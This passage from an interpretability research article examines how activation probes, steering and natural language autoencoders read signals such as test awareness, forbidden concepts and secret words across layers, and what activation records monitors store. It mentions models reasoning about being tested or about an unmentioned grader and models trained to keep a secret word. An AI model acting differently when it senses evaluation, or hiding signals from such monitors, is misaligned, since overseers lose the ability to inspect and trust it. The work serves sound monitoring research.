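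Evidence that the models use these directions is mixed. The probe scores hardly predicted which answers mentioned being in a test. In Qwen and Olmo models, adding the direction during generation raised a judge's rating of such remarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, but at full strength the added vector was as long as a typical activation. This shows that a large push along the direction can change what a model writes, which is weaker evidence of normal use than Gao and Gao's natural-strength test. Heidari and colleagues did not steer Nemotron.

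The choice of token matters just as much for forbidden topics. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) measures how much more strongly a probe detects a concept in Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt forbids mentioning it than when the prompt leaves it out. At the last token, the difference peaked at 0.28 at layer 3 and then shrank in deeper layers. With states averaged over all tokens, it peaked at 0.63 at layer 1 and stayed high across nearly the whole network.

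Part of that persistence is unavoidable, because the instruction names the concept and the average includes the tokens that name it. But the probe also detected concepts that the instruction described without naming, and in that test the largest difference, 0.53, was at layer 32. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that some middle-layer heads attended more to the forbidden words when the model was told to avoid them. None of these results involved intervening on the concept's direction, so they don't show that the readable signal drives the model's behaviour.

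### When late layers oppose an answer

People sometimes hope to find a model's real belief in its middle layers, before later layers change the answer. Gao and Gao's circuit does contain late components that push against an answer. In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 act against the most recent label. Removing them raised the preference for the correct label by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it.

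Here, these late-layer heads are correcting a bias, not spoiling a correct answer. The readers are biased towards recent labels, and without the opposing heads the model tends to choose whichever label came last. An intermediate state is therefore not a more accurate record of the answer.

Conflicts can also leave very little trace in the output. Gao and Gao swapped the labels "animal" and "food", so that the examples favoured one answer and the ordinary meanings of the words favoured the other. In Qwen3-4B, the examples contributed 2.87 nats towards one label and the meanings 2.52 towards the other, leaving a preference of 0.35. A single weak influence with no conflict could produce the same output. According to the paper, the influence of word meaning enters through the late layers, so a monitor that also recorded the readers' contribution could distinguish the two cases.

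To show that late layers replaced a correct answer, researchers would have to change those layers, recover the correct answer, and check that the same change didn't ruin answers that were already right. A good middle-layer probe alone wouldn't be enough. When Goel and colleagues used their probe to trigger interventions, asking the model to recheck its work or regenerating the previous step broke correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

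### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe an activation in words, so an auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and its reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the company treats a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly what an activation encodes.

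*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training goal as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(\mathrm{AR}(z),\, h)\big],$$

where $z$ is the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstructed activation. The paper compares NLAs with activation oracles, which are lightly fine-tuned copies of the monitored model that answer questions about activations placed in their prompt. It also includes the logit lens, used to list 30 tokens. All three work from the activation alone, so what they can report depends on which layer it came from.

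An NLA usually reads one layer, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) places about two thirds of the way up the model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA only on layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of these models, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, even though it had trained only on the latter. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA also described it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

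Bazzani and Mossing then trained a version that receives layers 8 to 35 as 28 separate inputs. It revealed the six words and the injected concepts more often than the original. Both tests favour early layers, since the researchers chose the six models for favouring those layers and also chose where to inject the concepts. On the other evaluations, the new version did about as well as the original or better.

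Reading more layers doesn't guarantee that the description will mention what they contain, because the new version still has to reconstruct only layer 24. Suppose a signal accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length of that layer's state. A description that leaves it out can still allow a cosine of 0.995, so mentioning the signal improves the training score by at most 0.005. Mentioning information that exists only at another layer may not improve the score at all.

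In the first 100 rounds of training, the NLAs became better at describing how the model solved mathematics problems and at indicating when a book was written. With further training, both abilities declined while the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions replaced details that matter to an auditor with details that help reconstruct the vector. They also consider that some information may be missing from the activations, or that the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it.

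The descriptions can also be wrong. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the original NLA mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fifty extra rounds of training with a reward for accurate claims reduced such errors, but the NLA then described injected concepts less often. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Despite these limits, text descriptions have been useful in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers examining Claude Opus 4.8 used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. An auditor can use such a description as a lead, but a description's failure to mention a signal is poor evidence that the signal is absent.

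Describing every token of a long conversation takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over tokens first. The secret words were easiest to recover at the start of the assistant's turn, and averaging over more tokens made them harder to find. Signs that the model had invented a result were about equally common throughout the invented passage, so averaging helped until the window grew longer than the passage. The useful amount of averaging depends on how many tokens the signal spans, just as it depends on how many layers the signal spans when averaging across layers.

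### Targets that most layers carry

Many properties can be read from almost every layer. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained a probe on each layer to recognise how two words are related, for example as opposites. The table shows the probes' accuracy in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

| Relation | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.72 | 0.74 |
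| Opposite meaning | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Second word more general | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Second word more specific | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The best layer beat the average by only 0.02 to 0.09. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test examples. The best layer was also uncertain and varied between relations and models. Using one reasonable middle layer would therefore lose little.

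These figures average the accuracies of separate probes, so they don't show how a probe would perform on an averaged state. The task also favours signals that persist across layers, because both words appear in the prompt and the probe reads an average over all tokens, so the information it starts from is present at every depth. That wouldn't be true of a result that the model computes midway and then discards. Diera and Scherp shifted the probe's decisions by changing individual features, but they did not test whether the model's own predictions changed.

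The toxicity and hallucination probes described earlier also worked about equally well over a range of neighbouring layers. For a known target like these, storing one layer is a sensible way to save space. But nobody can measure how well probes work at each layer for a target they haven't thought of yet.

### What to store

Storing everything quickly becomes impractical. The table shows the space needed for 1,000 tokens from a 32-layer model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, at two bytes per number.

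| Record | Space | What a later check can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| All layer states | 262 MB | Nothing about the states |
| One middle layer | 8.2 MB | Signals that fade before it or form after it |
| Final state | 8.2 MB | Signals that later layers erased, and the two sides of a conflict |
| Mean of all layers | 8.2 MB | The depth of a signal, and many brief or opposing signals |
| One probe score per layer | 0.06 MB | Properties that had no probe at the time |
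| A 150-token description of each position | about 0.6 MB | Whatever the text leaves out |

The best record is often the exact token sequence together with the model's weights. A developer who keeps both can recompute every state later, apart from small numerical differences, by running the text through the model again. The record must include the system prompt, any adapters (small sets of extra weights) and any steering. This method fails if the developer deletes the text for privacy reasons or retires the model, and it doesn't help a monitor that has to act while the model is still writing.

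When recomputing isn't possible, keeping all layers for a random sample of conversations is informative. Keeping every layer for 1 per cent of conversations takes about a third of the space of keeping one layer for all of them. Harmful cases are rare, so a random sample will contain few. It makes sense to add every flagged conversation and a matched set of harmless ones, because a later study needs both to measure how a signal changes with depth.

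For known targets, storing the score from each layer takes little space and lets researchers calculate how strongly the layers' errors are correlated. With each score, they should record the token position, the layer number, and whether the vector comes from before or after normalisation. They should also note whether they trained a new probe at each layer or reused one direction, because Gao and Gao's signal would appear to fade under one procedure and persist under the other. If they test whether the model uses the signal, they should record the strength of the intervention, the size of the signal in normal text, and the effect of a random direction of the same length.
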